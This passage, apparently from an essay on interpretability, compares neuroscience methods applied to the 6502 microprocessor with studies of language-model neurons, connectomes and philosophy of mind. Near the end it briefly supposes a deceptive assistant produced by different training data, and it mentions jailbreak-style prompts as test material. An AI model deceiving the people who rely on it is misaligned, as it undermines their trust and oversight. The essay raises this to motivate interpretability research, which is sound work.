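A critic could also call the experiment crude, because the chip only started each game and Jonas and Kording applied standard methods without adapting them to a processor. Improbable Research's *How well scientists understand how to figure out how the brain works…* approvingly quoted an essay that described the chip's behaviour as its ability to "boot and run" three games, which overstates what it did. The limited recordings were a weakness. Recording longer play would probably have shortened the list of transistors that seemed specific to one game, because each game would have used more combinations of numbers, but it would not have explained what any of the remaining transistors did.

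Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, returned to the 6502 to test whether an improved method would give better results. They asked which transistors affect which others, the kind of question for which the 2017 paper had used Granger causality. The wiring diagram lists which transistors share a wire but not the direction of influence, so they altered transistors one at a time and looked at what changed.

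They divided the recording into stretches of 128 half-ticks of the chip's clock. In the middle of each stretch they changed the state of one transistor and compared every other transistor with its state in an undisturbed run over the next half-tick, which they divided into 30 steps. If $x_j$ is transistor $j$'s state in the undisturbed run and $x_j^{(i)}$ is its state after the change to transistor $i$, then

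$$\text{effect of } i \text{ on } j = \text{average over the 30 steps of } \left| x_j^{(i)} - x_j \right|.$$

They counted $i$ as a cause of $j$ whenever this was above zero. The short window excluded most indirect effects, which would otherwise have spread through the chip. They repeated the procedure for 320 stretches, leaving out transistors whose activity duplicated another's. In the first stretch, only about 300 of some 36,000 pairs had a causal link.

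The results depended heavily on when the researchers intervened. Changing transistor 452, which leads to the wire that carries the clock signal, affected many transistors at one moment, a few at another and almost none at a third. Wang and Kording attributed this partly to signals from the Atari's graphics chip, which the processor was responding to. Changing transistor 134 at the moment they chose had no effect on any of the transistors it was wired to.

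Knowing the true links, they tested how many a program could recover from recordings alone. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on pairs of transistor recordings labeled with whether one transistor affected the other. The training pairs came from half of the transistors while the chip ran Donkey Kong. The test pairs came from the other half, at different times and from all three games. The scores below are average precision, which measures how many real links a method puts near the top of its list of likely links. A perfect list scores 1, and random guessing scores about the proportion of pairs that have a link, which was under 0.01 in the first stretch.

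| Method | Donkey Kong | Pitfall | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained estimator | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Granger causality | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Correlation | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Mutual information | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| VAR-LiNGAM | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Mutual information measures any statistical dependence between two signals, while VAR-LiNGAM assumes that causes combine by addition and that the noise does not follow a bell curve. The trained estimator assumed much less and did far better than any hand-designed method, so the critic is partly right, and some of the failure in 2017 came from the choice of method.

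The trained method needs many examples with known causes from the same kind of system, though. When the researchers trained it on a single stretch of the chip's activity, its score fell to about 0.25. On simulated brain scans it scored around 0.9 in most cases, but on three simulations with unfamiliar dynamics it scored between 0.31 and 0.41, about as badly as the older methods. Wang and Kording noted that neither medicine nor neuroscience has a large collection of recordings with known causes. People who study language models have less need for such an estimator because they can change the model themselves and observe the effects.

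But even a perfect map of causal links would not be enough to explain what the chip computes. In the one-bit adder, the digit of the answer and the outgoing carry both depend on the same three inputs, $a$, $b$ and $c$, so the map would show three arrows into each and nothing to distinguish them. A circuit that only detected whether all three inputs were 1 would have the same three arrows. Some links also depend on the values of the other inputs. When $a$ and $b$ are both 0, the outgoing carry is 0 whatever $c$ is, so a researcher who changed $c$ then would conclude that it had no effect on the carry. Someone who tried all eight combinations of inputs could tell these circuits apart, but would still have to notice that eight of the adders in a row add two numbers. The links help with that step by showing which parts to consider together, but the researcher would have to supply the idea of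 addition.

### A game's logic is in its program

Sejnowski also pointed out that a chip keeps its software separate from its hardware, while in the brain "the software is the hardware". A post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns made this a more specific objection to Jonas and Kording's lesion study. Everything distinctive about Donkey Kong is in its program, which the chip reads from a cartridge. The post compares the designs of the Intel 80386 processor and the Windows NT operating system. Windows NT consists entirely of things the processor does, but nobody could work out its design from the processor's. The post therefore argues that breaking transistors to learn about Donkey Kong confuses the hardware level with the software level. In its view, researchers should have tested whether the damaged chip could still do general computing tasks, such as adding, comparing numbers or holding something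 in memory.

According to the post, Jonas answered that nobody can be sure the brain doesn't also run a vast layer of software. The post accepts that but considers such a layer unlikely, because damage to a particular brain region very often removes a particular ability, while breaking a transistor in the 6502 usually stopped all three games or none. This difference is evidence that brains are not general-purpose machines in the way the 6502 is. It's weaker evidence about what any one region does, since the broken carry wire in the two-digit adder also produced a very specific loss.

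The complaint is right that the processor alone could not have revealed the rules of Donkey Kong. But the recordings covered every wire on the chip, including the eight that bring in the program's instructions, so the data contained every instruction that ran while the game started up. Reading those instructions would have required knowing the chip's instruction code, and the standard methods of neuroscience don't look for that kind of code.

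A language model is also software running on general-purpose chips, and breaking the transistors in those chips would reveal very little about it. One reader of the post gave the example of a network that recognises cats. An ordinary computer simulates its neurons one at a time, so a single broken transistor could affect all of them. Deleting one unit in the software is the equivalent of damaging one neuron. Interpretability researchers do this when they ablate part of a model, so the mismatch of levels in the chip study doesn't directly carry over to their work.

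When a prompt sets out the rules of an invented game and a language model plays it, the prompt acts somewhat like a program and the model somewhat like a processor. A part of the model that is necessary for the game may be a general part that many other prompts would use, like the adder in the 6502.

### Layers that engineers keep apart

In the blog essay *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, the neuroscientist Luigi Petrucco uses the idea of "abstraction segregation" to explain why neuroscience's methods should do better on brains and language models than on chips. Engineers build computers in layers and deliberately hide the details of each layer from the ones above and below. The people who write a game and the people who lay out the transistors do not need to know about each other's work. As long as the connection between two layers stays the same, engineers can redesign one without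 touching the other. As a result, a transistor's activity need not be closely related to what is happening in the game.

Brains have no such division. The only way to change what an animal does is to change how its neurons grow, connect and fire, and the changes must be gradual because the animal has to keep functioning. Petrucco writes that "Learning does not refactor", meaning that it never replaces a self-contained part with one rewritten from scratch. Training a language model is similar. The algorithm calculates how much each weight contributed to an error in the model's output and adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Success at the task therefore shapes every part directly, and Petrucco expects the parts to reflect what the task is about.

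The essay's evidence is that researchers have found more with the same methods in brains and trained networks than in the chip. Neuroscientists have found cells that respond to a particular person, such as the actress Jennifer Aniston. They have also erased specific memories in animals, and surgeons have evoked vivid experiences by stimulating the brain with small currents. Researchers on language models have found units with recognisable meanings and changed a model's behaviour by turning them up or down. Petrucco doesn't count these results as thorough understanding and doesn't know of a more rigorous version of the argument. The essay claims that correlating a part's activity with the outside world is reasonable in a system that learned, but mostly pointless in one that engineers built in layers.

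### Single neurons in trained networks

If Petrucco is right, individual parts of a trained network should have jobs that people can describe in terms of the text or pictures the network handles. For several years the evidence was against this. One neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023 an automated project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure.

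Cammarata, who started that project, now thinks the field gave up on neurons too early. An estimated 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and between 2% and 4% remain unexplained. Many of a neuron's apparently unrelated jobs turned out to be offshoots of a single one. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy" and grew during training to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another neuron responds to text about the Titanic. An automated tool assigned it extra, unrelated jobs because the tool used only the preceding words, when the neuron was often predicting the word "boat".

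Cammarata also went back to InceptionV1, the image network in which researchers first saw the problem. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret. Between 99% and 100% of them were after changes to the architecture that engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn, with the same training data and network size. This partly supports Petrucco's idea, because it shows that a learned network can have very legible parts. But the original InceptionV1 had learned its task too, so learning does not guarantee legible parts.

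What a neuron responds to can be a poor guide to what it does, as with the transistors that seemed tuned to brightness. Shone and Dunlap, of Anthropic, therefore examined what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" when the text is about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper or about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention John. The neuron seems to have two unrelated jobs when judged by its inputs, although it adds the same name in both cases. Looking at outputs, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

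Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, came closer to the standard of understanding a part well enough to build a replacement. AI agents ran experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote a short description of each. The researchers then removed a neuron and had another model simulate its activations from the description alone. Where the neuron was strongly active, the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Using the descriptions, a model also wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A model given a description could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire, but the comparison was with random text, which made the test easy.

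In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons give as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do, and used neurons to trace circuits. These results make a good case that single neurons in language models are worth studying and are more meaningful than single transistors in the 6502.

How much they simplify the whole model is a separate question. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the part of the model they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous author inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed if the same rise in error was allowed. Larger models needed more neurons on each token, but a smaller share of their total. Across the Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion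 parameters, the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. Even if all 286,000 neurons had clear labels, nobody could hold an explanation of a single word in mind without also grouping the neurons in some way.

The choice of text matters too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests testing the neuron descriptions on nonsense, on prompts that trick a model past its safeguards, and on new patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. The last test would directly check cases where the prompt works like a program. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a reason to expect surprises from such tests. Hewitt trained one steering pattern that pushed a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Two other patterns each steered towards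 one task, but together they steered towards a third, unrelated task. So a pattern's effect in one setting can be a poor guide to its effect in another, even in a network with legible neurons.

Each transistor in the 6502 also has one simple job, which an engineer can state exactly, so complicated or multiple jobs were never the obstacle to understanding the chip. The neurons are easier to recognise because their jobs often correspond to things people already have words for, such as Colorado or the Titanic, and a researcher can identify them without first having a theory of the machine. But finding a Titanic neuron, like finding the grandmother cell in Marr's argument, doesn't explain the procedure that the neuron is part of.

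### Nervous systems with known wiring

Neuroscientists have complete wiring diagrams for a few small nervous systems, which provide a biological check on Petrucco's argument. The oldest is for *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published it in 1986 after tracing the worm's wiring through thousands of electron microscope images. Seol (2026) uses the worm as a companion example to the 6502 in *The Giant Hippocampus*. Forty years after the diagram was published, neuroscientists still cannot use it to fully explain how the worm turns what it senses into what it does.

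The map did yield correct predictions. In 2017 Gang Yan and colleagues used it to calculate which neurons the worm needs to control its muscles. Earlier experiments had already linked most of these neurons to movement, but one, called PDB, had no known role. When the researchers killed PDB with a laser, the worm's large body bends changed. The prediction, like the result of a lesion experiment, covered whether the neuron mattered but not what it computed.

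Francesco Randi and colleagues measured how signals travel by activating neurons one at a time with light and recording the responses of others across the worm's head. Their *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023) covers 23,433 pairs of neurons. The measured signals differed from what models based on the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift to other neurons without any direct connection between them. Some of these signals took effect in less than a second. In mutant worms that could not release the peptides normally, many of the unexplained signals disappeared. The atlas also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring did.

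The worm's wiring diagram was missing a whole channel of communication, and in other animals, even knowing the connections leaves much about a circuit unexplained. Crabs and lobsters have a small circuit that drives a steady rhythm in part of the stomach, and neuroscientists have known its connections for decades. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit, all with the same wiring but with different connection strengths and cell properties. Many very different combinations produced almost identical rhythms. Precisely measuring one animal's circuit would therefore give only one of many solutions, and would not show which of its details the rhythm depends on.

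The fruit fly has a much larger brain, and its wiring diagram has led to more successful models. Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues published the diagram for an adult female in 2024, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a simulation of almost the whole brain, giving every neuron the same simple electrical properties. Other researchers had predicted from the microscope images which chemical each neuron releases, and Shiu's team used those predictions to decide whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours. When they activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the simulation correctly picked out neurons that real flies need to begin feeding. For such a simple model, it worked strikingly well on short paths from a sense to a movement, but it left out neuropeptides and anything else that might make a hungry fly behave differently from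 a full one.

Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a network model of the fly's visual system using the measured connections of 64 types of cell. They did not know the properties of the cells or the exact strengths of the connections, so they set these values by training the network to detect motion, which earlier experiments had shown that part of the brain does. The trained network's activity agreed with recordings from 26 earlier studies that were not used in the training. The researchers had supplied the theory that Jonas and Kording said was missing from the analysis of large datasets. In Marr's terms, they started with the problem the system solves and used the wiring to find out how it solves it.

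In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025), Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar built pairs of artificial networks with identical wiring but different cell properties, and trained one to imitate the other. The wiring often did not determine a network's activity, even when both networks performed the same task. Recording from a small subset of the neurons often removed the ambiguity. In the same year, Alexander Bates and colleagues extended the fly wiring diagram to a brain and nerve cord from a single animal, which lets researchers trace paths from the senses to the neurons that move the muscles. Even with more complete maps, the models built on them still need some recorded activity or a known task.

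Researchers do have most of these missing pieces for a language model. Its weights include the strength and sign of every connection, researchers know the rule for each unit, and no chemical signals pass between units outside the wiring. In that respect the worm and the fly understate the value of internal access. But researchers could make sense of the fly's visual system partly because they already knew that it detects motion. They have no comparable knowledge of what most parts of a language model do, and the crab's circuit shows that having exact numbers does not reveal which details matter.

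### Prediction and explanation

In The Transmitter's *Trading places*, the neuroscientist Samuel Gershman describes how neuroscience and machine learning have swapped approaches. Neuroscientists increasingly judge models by how well they predict recordings. Brain-Score, for example, ranks models on a public leaderboard. Machine learning researchers, who used to care mainly about prediction, now look for causal mechanisms using tools much like those of neuroscience. Gershman asked eight neuroscientists whether prediction can replace explanation in their field, and whether mapping circuits adequately explains either deep learning or the brain.

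Gershman himself argues in his essay that prediction is not enough. L-DOPA, a drug for Parkinson's disease, relieves symptoms by raising dopamine levels, and it can also cause headaches. A program could use the headaches to predict which patients will improve. But if the patients took a painkiller, the headaches would go and the improvement would remain, so the prediction would fail. A causal explanation consists of the relationships that hold under such interventions, and finding them requires measuring and changing the parts. Likewise, a model of the fly's brain that matches recordings but makes wrong predictions when researchers silence a neuron has not captured the mechanism.

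Gershman doubts that neuroscience has much to offer on circuits. Mathematical results suggest that finding a complete circuit can take an impractical number of interventions, and changing a part can alter a behaviour in a specific way even when the behaviour does not normally depend on that part. Gershman has the same doubts about neuroscience itself, where researchers have known for nearly a decade that their tools failed on the 6502. Gershman thinks they keep using these tools largely because nobody has devised better ones.

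## Arguments that a physical description does not supply a psychology

Gershman complained that neuroscience lacks good tools, which someone may still invent. But several philosophers have argued that even a complete and correct account of a system's physical parts would not be enough to work out what the system perceives, believes or wants. They wrote about brains and imaginary machines, but their arguments apply equally to a language model whose weights are all known.

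People cite these arguments to support three claims that are easy to confuse. The most extreme is that internals are irrelevant, because what a system believes or wants depends only on how it behaves. A more modest claim is that internals are insufficient without theory, because even if the evidence is there, nobody can recognise it without some idea of what to look for. The third is that internals constrain theory, because what researchers find inside a system can show that a psychological theory is wrong. The second and third claims are compatible, but the first contradicts the third.

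Few philosophers now accept that a system's internal workings are irrelevant to its psychology. Two calculators can give identical results even if one adds column by column and the other looks up each answer in a stored table of every sum that fits on its display. Only the first works out the answer. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block made the same point about conversation by imagining a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything a person could type within an hour. Most people who hear of this machine deny that it is intelligent, so they must be judging intelligence by something besides behaviour.

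### Leibniz's mill

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz gave the oldest of these arguments in section 17 of the *Monadology* (1714). He imagined a machine that could think, sense and perceive, enlarged until a person could walk inside it as into a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to something without parts, and not to a machine.

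As Lodge (2014) points out in *Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited*, the mill adds no premise of its own. It only makes vivid how little a mechanical explanation has to work with. Without it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine has nothing to explain its properties except the sizes, shapes and motions of its parts.
2. Sizes, shapes and motions cannot explain perception.
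3. A thing has only the properties that its nature can explain.
4. Therefore, no machine perceives.

Most of Leibniz's opponents would have accepted the third premise, although John Locke thought God might have added the power of thought to matter. The second premise is the weak one, and scholars disagree about why Leibniz believed it. He may have believed it just because he found a mechanical explanation of perception inconceivable. But in 1702 he wrote to another critic, Pierre Bayle, that being unable to conceive of something does not prove it impossible.

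The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Philosophy of Mind* finds a better reason in Leibniz's other writings. For Leibniz, to perceive is to represent many things in a single, indivisible "I". Matter is always divisible, so it can't be the "I" that perceives. A materialist can reply that something divisible can hold a single representation. A calculator, for example, can store the single number 37 in eight separate switches. This shows that many parts can together hold one content, though it doesn't explain how anyone comes to have a unified experience.

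The calculator also casts doubt on what the visitor to the mill can conclude. Someone who walked through a calculator the size of a mill would see every part but never notice that the machine was adding, because they would lack the idea of carrying a digit. The engineer who follows every transistor can miss the addition in the same way.

Leibniz's mill argument covers more than consciousness. In the *Monadology* he writes of "perception, and what depends upon it", which seems to include thinking and sensing, and in another version he mentions only sense and thought. He also believed in unconscious perceptions, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottfried Leibniz* lists self-consciousness as just one of the more elevated kinds of perception. Modern readers often take the argument to be about consciousness, though, and the Stanford entry compares it with recent arguments that physical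 descriptions leave out the felt quality of experience.

The reply from the calculator works much better for cognition than for consciousness. Computers are examples of how parts that only push one another can store information, compare it and draw conclusions from it. Nobody has shown in a comparable way how such parts could produce a feeling. Leibniz's argument therefore gives little reason to doubt that researchers can find out how a language model recalls the capital of Texas, but much more reason to doubt that they can find out in the same way whether the model feels anything.

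### Putnam's peg

Hilary Putnam thought that questions about what minds are made of missed the point. In *Philosophy and our mental life*, a paper he gave at Berkeley in 1973, he described a board with two holes, a round one an inch across and a square one an inch high. A cubical peg a sixteenth of an inch smaller than the square hole goes through that hole but not the round one, because the peg and board are rigid and the peg's face measures about 1.33 inches from corner to corner, too wide for the round hole.

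A physicist with unlimited computing power could also treat the peg as a lattice of atoms, calculate every path the lattice might take, and find that none leads through the round hole. Putnam denied that this would explain anything, or allowed at most that it would be a "terrible explanation". The two relevant facts, shape and rigidity, are lost among trillions of irrelevant ones. The calculation also applies only to this peg, while the geometrical explanation applies to any rigid peg of any material.

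Putnam makes a parallel argument about minds. A good explanation identifies the features that matter and applies to other cases that share them. In a mind, the feature that matters is how its states lead to one another. Different materials could have this same organisation, just as a computer made of cogs can go through the same steps as an electronic one. A description of the particles obscures that organisation and covers only one case, so even a perfect deduction of someone's behaviour from physics would not explain their mental life.

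The same paper extends the point from physics to software. Putnam had earlier proposed that a psychological state is a state of a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer, but he now withdrew the idea. The complete state of such a machine determines everything it does next. If pain were such a state, it would also determine whether the person is about to say "three", which it does not. Jealousy fits even less well, because it depends on years of learning about other people. A record of all of a language model's activations at one moment has the same problem. Even if the model has beliefs, a belief would be at most one aspect of that record, and the record does not come with its aspects labeled.

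Andrew Lugg, in *Putnam on reductionism*, answered an earlier version of the argument by saying that a reductionist can agree that the deduction is unrevealing and still maintain that the higher-level facts follow from physics, which is all that reduction requires. Putnam had also objected that the laws of economics depend on circumstances that are accidental as far as physics is concerned. Lugg replied that Kepler's laws of planetary motion don't follow from Newton's laws alone either, because they also require the sun to be much heavier than the planets, and most people still count them as a triumph of reduction. In *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, Sober (1999) adds that people sometimes want an explanation that covers many cases and sometimes one that treats a single case in depth, and that no rule of science makes the broader one better.

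Putnam's example of the square peg and the round hole gives no reason to avoid looking inside things, whatever one thinks of reduction. Explaining why the peg doesn't fit requires finding out that it is square and rigid, since a soft rubber peg might squeeze through. Putnam objects to describing the peg atom by atom. Interpretability researchers who look for features and circuits rather than listing weights already avoid that kind of description.

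### Fodor and the many forms of money

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, separated two ideas that people often treat as one. The first is that every event a science describes is a physical event. Jerry Fodor accepted this. The second is that every science reduces to physics, which he thought was probably false. Suppose psychology has a law that anything in state $S_1$ goes into state $S_2$. To reduce it, physics must supply a matching law and two "bridge laws" that link the vocabularies:

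$$S_1x \rightarrow S_2x$$

$$S_1x \leftrightarrow P_1x, \qquad S_2x \leftrightarrow P_2x, \qquad P_1x \rightarrow P_2x$$

Here $P_1$ and $P_2$ must be kinds of thing that physics itself has laws about.

Fodor's example was Gresham's law in economics, that bad money drives out good. If silver coins and cheap copies have the same face value, people spend the copies and hoard the silver. The law is about monetary exchanges, which can involve strings of shell beads, dollar bills or a signature on a cheque. Each exchange obeys the laws of physics, but a physical description that covered all of them would be a long list joined by "or", and Fodor argued that such lists don't yield laws. For example, it is a law that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates and a law that friction produces heat, but it is not a law that "sunlight on green plants or friction" produces "carbohydrates or heat".

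The argument about psychology is then short:

1. Psychology reduces to neuroscience only if a law pairs each psychological kind with one neural kind.
2. The same psychological kind can probably occur in brains that work differently, and in machines with no neurons at all.
3. So there are probably no such laws, and psychology does not reduce, even if every psychological event is a physical one.

Fodor argued that even if brains were in plain view, "we wouldn't know what to look for", because nobody has a theory that sorts neural events into psychological kinds. He was answering reductionists who might think that psychology exists only because brains are hidden inside skulls.

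William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale questioned the second premise in 1999. Neuroscientists learn a great deal about human vision from monkeys, which would be surprising if the same function took a different physical form in every species. Bechtel and Mundale suspected that philosophers had skewed the comparison by describing psychological states coarsely and brain states in minute detail. Hunger in a person and hunger in an octopus look like the same state only if one ignores most of what each animal does when hungry.

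Ruth Millikan argues in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* that if psychological terms name functions that many different mechanisms can perform, no single science can cover everything they apply to. Human, ape, Martian and robot psychology would have to be separate sciences. If she is right, a researcher who finds something in a language model that functions as a belief cannot assume that it also behaves like a human belief in other ways.

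Fodor's argument is weaker against someone who studies a single model. That researcher needs only the mechanism that performs a function in that model, not a law that covers every possible mind, though even one model might perform the same function differently on different occasions. Fodor thought the real purpose of reduction was to find the physical mechanisms that make events conform to psychological laws, and to explain why events sometimes don't conform. So his argument supports the claim that internals are insufficient without theory, but also implies that they are relevant.

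### Dennett's two black boxes

Daniel Dennett turned Fodor's remark about not knowing what to look for into a story, which began as an impromptu reply to a talk at Harvard in 1990. In the version in *Two Black Boxes* (Dennett, 1992), a long copper wire connects two large boxes. Box A has two buttons, *a* and *b*, and box B has red, green and amber lights. The red light flashes whenever someone presses *a*, and the green light whenever someone presses *b*. Scientists repeat this a few billion times without an exception, and the amber light never comes on.

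The scientists tap the wire and find that each press sends a different string of 10,000 ones and zeros, not the one kind of pulse for red and another for green that they expected. They open box B and find an ordinary supercomputer with an enormous program. They can trace how any given string leads, through billions of steps, to a red or green flash, and they understand every step. But they cannot find what the red strings have in common. When they alter a string on its way down the wire, the amber light almost always comes on. There are about $10^{3010}$ possible strings, and nearly all of them light amber. The only way to learn a new string's colour is to run it through box B or simulate the box's program by hand.

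Box A contains another supercomputer, of a different make and running a different program. A fast internal clock determines which parts of its memory it uses, so the box never sends the same string twice. The scientists also find that the wrong light flashes about once in a billion presses. Even with full internal access to both boxes and to the wire, they still can't explain why pressing *a* almost always makes the red light flash.

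Then the two programmers who built the boxes arrive and explain how they work. Al had filled box A with facts about baseball, weather, biology and history, and with rules for drawing conclusions from them. Bo, who is Swedish, had independently done the same for box B in another programming language. Pressing button *a* makes A select a statement it has stored or inferred as true and send it to B in English, using a standard code for letters. B translates the sentence and checks it against its own store. It flashes red if the sentence comes out true, green if it comes out false, and amber if the string is not a proper English sentence. Anyone who knows this can make B flash red by sending it "Whales don't fly" in the same code. The rare errors come from the few points on which Al's and Bo's facts disagree.

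Dennett concluded that the physical account fully explains each string but leaves out the pattern. Some purely formal description of all the red strings must exist, but it would be hopelessly long, and nobody could use it to write a new red string. A description in terms of truth or belief is short and works for new cases, so in practice the pattern cannot be explained without such terms. Some philosophers in the story object that B has only "as if" beliefs. Al and Bo ask whether the philosophers would say the same if they had found two people in the boxes, playing the same trick. A brain also works by physical steps, so the objection would apply equally to people.

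Dennett stipulates that the scientists fail, and one can dispute that. A codebreaker who saw the strings would soon have tried reading them as text. But the codebreaker would succeed by bringing in an outside idea, that the strings might be language, so this reply concedes most of Dennett's point. It does count against the conclusion that opening the boxes was pointless. Some of the "facts" in the databases have since proved false, so the red light means that a sentence is true according to B's database. Without opening B, the scientists would have to find its mistakes by testing one sentence after another, but once they knew what the database was, they could look the mistakes up in it.

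### Where a theory could come from

Marr's comparison between neurons and feathers suggests one way the scientists might have found the missing idea. He wrote that the shapes of feathers and wings make sense only to someone who knows aerodynamics. His argument assumes that parts make sense only in light of the problem they solve, and that a description of the parts does not include the problem. If both assumptions hold, studying neurons alone cannot explain perception. The weak point is that parts can reveal something about the problem. Engineers, for example, have designed quieter fan blades based on the comb-like fringe on an owl's wing feathers. Marr recommended studying the problem as well as the feathers.

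Theories can also come from behaviour. In the 1950s the dominant school, behaviourism, wanted psychology to study stimuli and responses and leave inner processes alone. In the cognitive revolution that followed, psychologists began to explain behaviour by inner computations, with almost no access to the brain. Noam Chomsky argued in 1959 that learned responses could not explain how people understand sentences they have never met. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote programs that solved problems and compared the steps with what people said while thinking aloud. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people whether two drawings showed the same object from different angles. The time people took to answer rose linearly with the angle, as if they were turning the object in their minds at about 60 degrees a second. Full internal access is therefore not necessary for a good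 theory of inner processes, and people who have it may still need to get their theories from behaviour. But psychologists then argued for decades about whether the mind turns something like a picture or works through something like a list of statements. John Anderson showed in 1978 that behaviour alone could not easily decide, because either kind of representation could produce the same responses when paired with suitable processes. Access to internals could help settle this kind of dispute.

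In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), John Krakauer and colleagues argued that new tools for switching circuits on and off had encouraged researchers to skip the careful study of behaviour. An intervention can show that a circuit is necessary for an action, but not what the action consists of or which parts of it need explaining. They proposed using behavioural work to provide understanding and interventions on the brain to test what causes what.

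The slowness of people with Parkinson's disease, who lose dopamine-producing cells, is one example. In 2007, Pietro Mazzoni and colleagues asked patients to reach for a target at set speeds. The patients could reach as fast and as accurately as healthy people, but they needed more attempts to produce the same number of fast movements. This suggested that they had become reluctant to spend effort on moving, rather than unable to move fast. A neuroscientist who knows this will look for how dopamine affects effort, while one who doesn't may look for the wrong thing. However, researchers had to examine brains to learn that dopamine was involved, because timing arm movements could not have shown it.

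### Whether a short enough theory exists

All these arguments assume that there is a short, good description to find, like "the strings are true sentences". For artificial networks, *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) asked what understanding could mean when researchers already know every connection, the learning rule and every training example. Konrad Kording, who had co-written the microprocessor paper, and Timothy Lillicrap gave a pessimistic answer in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). They pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Researchers understand those lines and teach them to students. After training, they also have a complete description of the network, but nobody feels that they grasp how it tells a cat from a dog.

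Lillicrap and Kording thought the difference lay in the length of the description required. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparable set of rules for the board game Go. Any short list leaves out much that would improve play, which is why books on Go have never produced a perfect player. Recognising objects similarly depends on many facts that cannot be deduced from a principle. Adults know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often carry them, and that a famous song features red ones. Researchers who tried to shrink networks trained on a standard set of photographs could not readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even the shrunken networks were unreadable.

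They argued that understanding needs a compact description, and that no compact description works well for a network that can handle a complicated world. They rejected a comparison with gases, where temperature and pressure summarise the motion of countless atoms, because the atoms in a gas are interchangeable and their past soon stops affecting them, while each neuron may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. They advised neuroscientists to study how the brain learns instead of how it works once it has learned.

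The weakest step in the argument is from facts to procedures. An encyclopedia cannot be compressed into three rules either, but anyone can learn in a minute how its entries are arranged and how to find one. A trained network could likewise hold millions of particulars and retrieve them in a way that is easy to describe. Lillicrap and Kording left this possibility open, writing that an "intermediate language" for describing trained networks might exist, and that the test would be whether people could use it to write a good network without training.

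Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, conjecture that people can understand the procedures a network uses on new cases, and they say that mechanistic interpretability is intractable if this is false. They agree that understanding involves compression, although they note that a zip file is compressed and no easier to understand. They are hopeful because a network that handles new cases well must have found regularities in its training data, and regularities make short descriptions possible. The conjecture might fail even if the regularities are real, because a description can be much shorter than the network and still too long for a person to understand.

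Studying the learning rule would not answer psychological questions about a particular model. The same training code can produce an honest assistant from one set of examples and a deceptive one from another. To find out which kind a model is, someone must examine its training data, behaviour or internals. They may not need a compact account of the whole model. Understanding one small part of an assistant's computation might be enough to learn whether it had registered that a bank transfer failed.

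### How internals correct a theory

Patricia Churchland rejected the idea that psychology could proceed independently of neuroscience. In *Neurophilosophy* (1986), she argued that Putnam and Fodor had set a standard for reduction that even physics does not meet. Temperature in a gas is the average kinetic energy of its molecules, but it is something different in a solid and different again in a vacuum, which has no molecules. Physicists accept a separate reduction for each kind of case and don't conclude that temperature is independent of physics. Churchland thought psychologists could do the same for each kind of brain.

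Churchland also expected theories of the mind and of the brain to correct each other as they developed. Research on memory shows how this can happen. In 1953 surgeons removed parts of both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards he could not remember new events for more than a few moments. But when the psychologist Brenda Milner had him practise tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, he improved from day to day, although he never remembered having done it before. Many psychologists had treated memory as one ability. They came to divide it because of the surgery's effects, and they used Milner's careful tests of behaviour to decide where.

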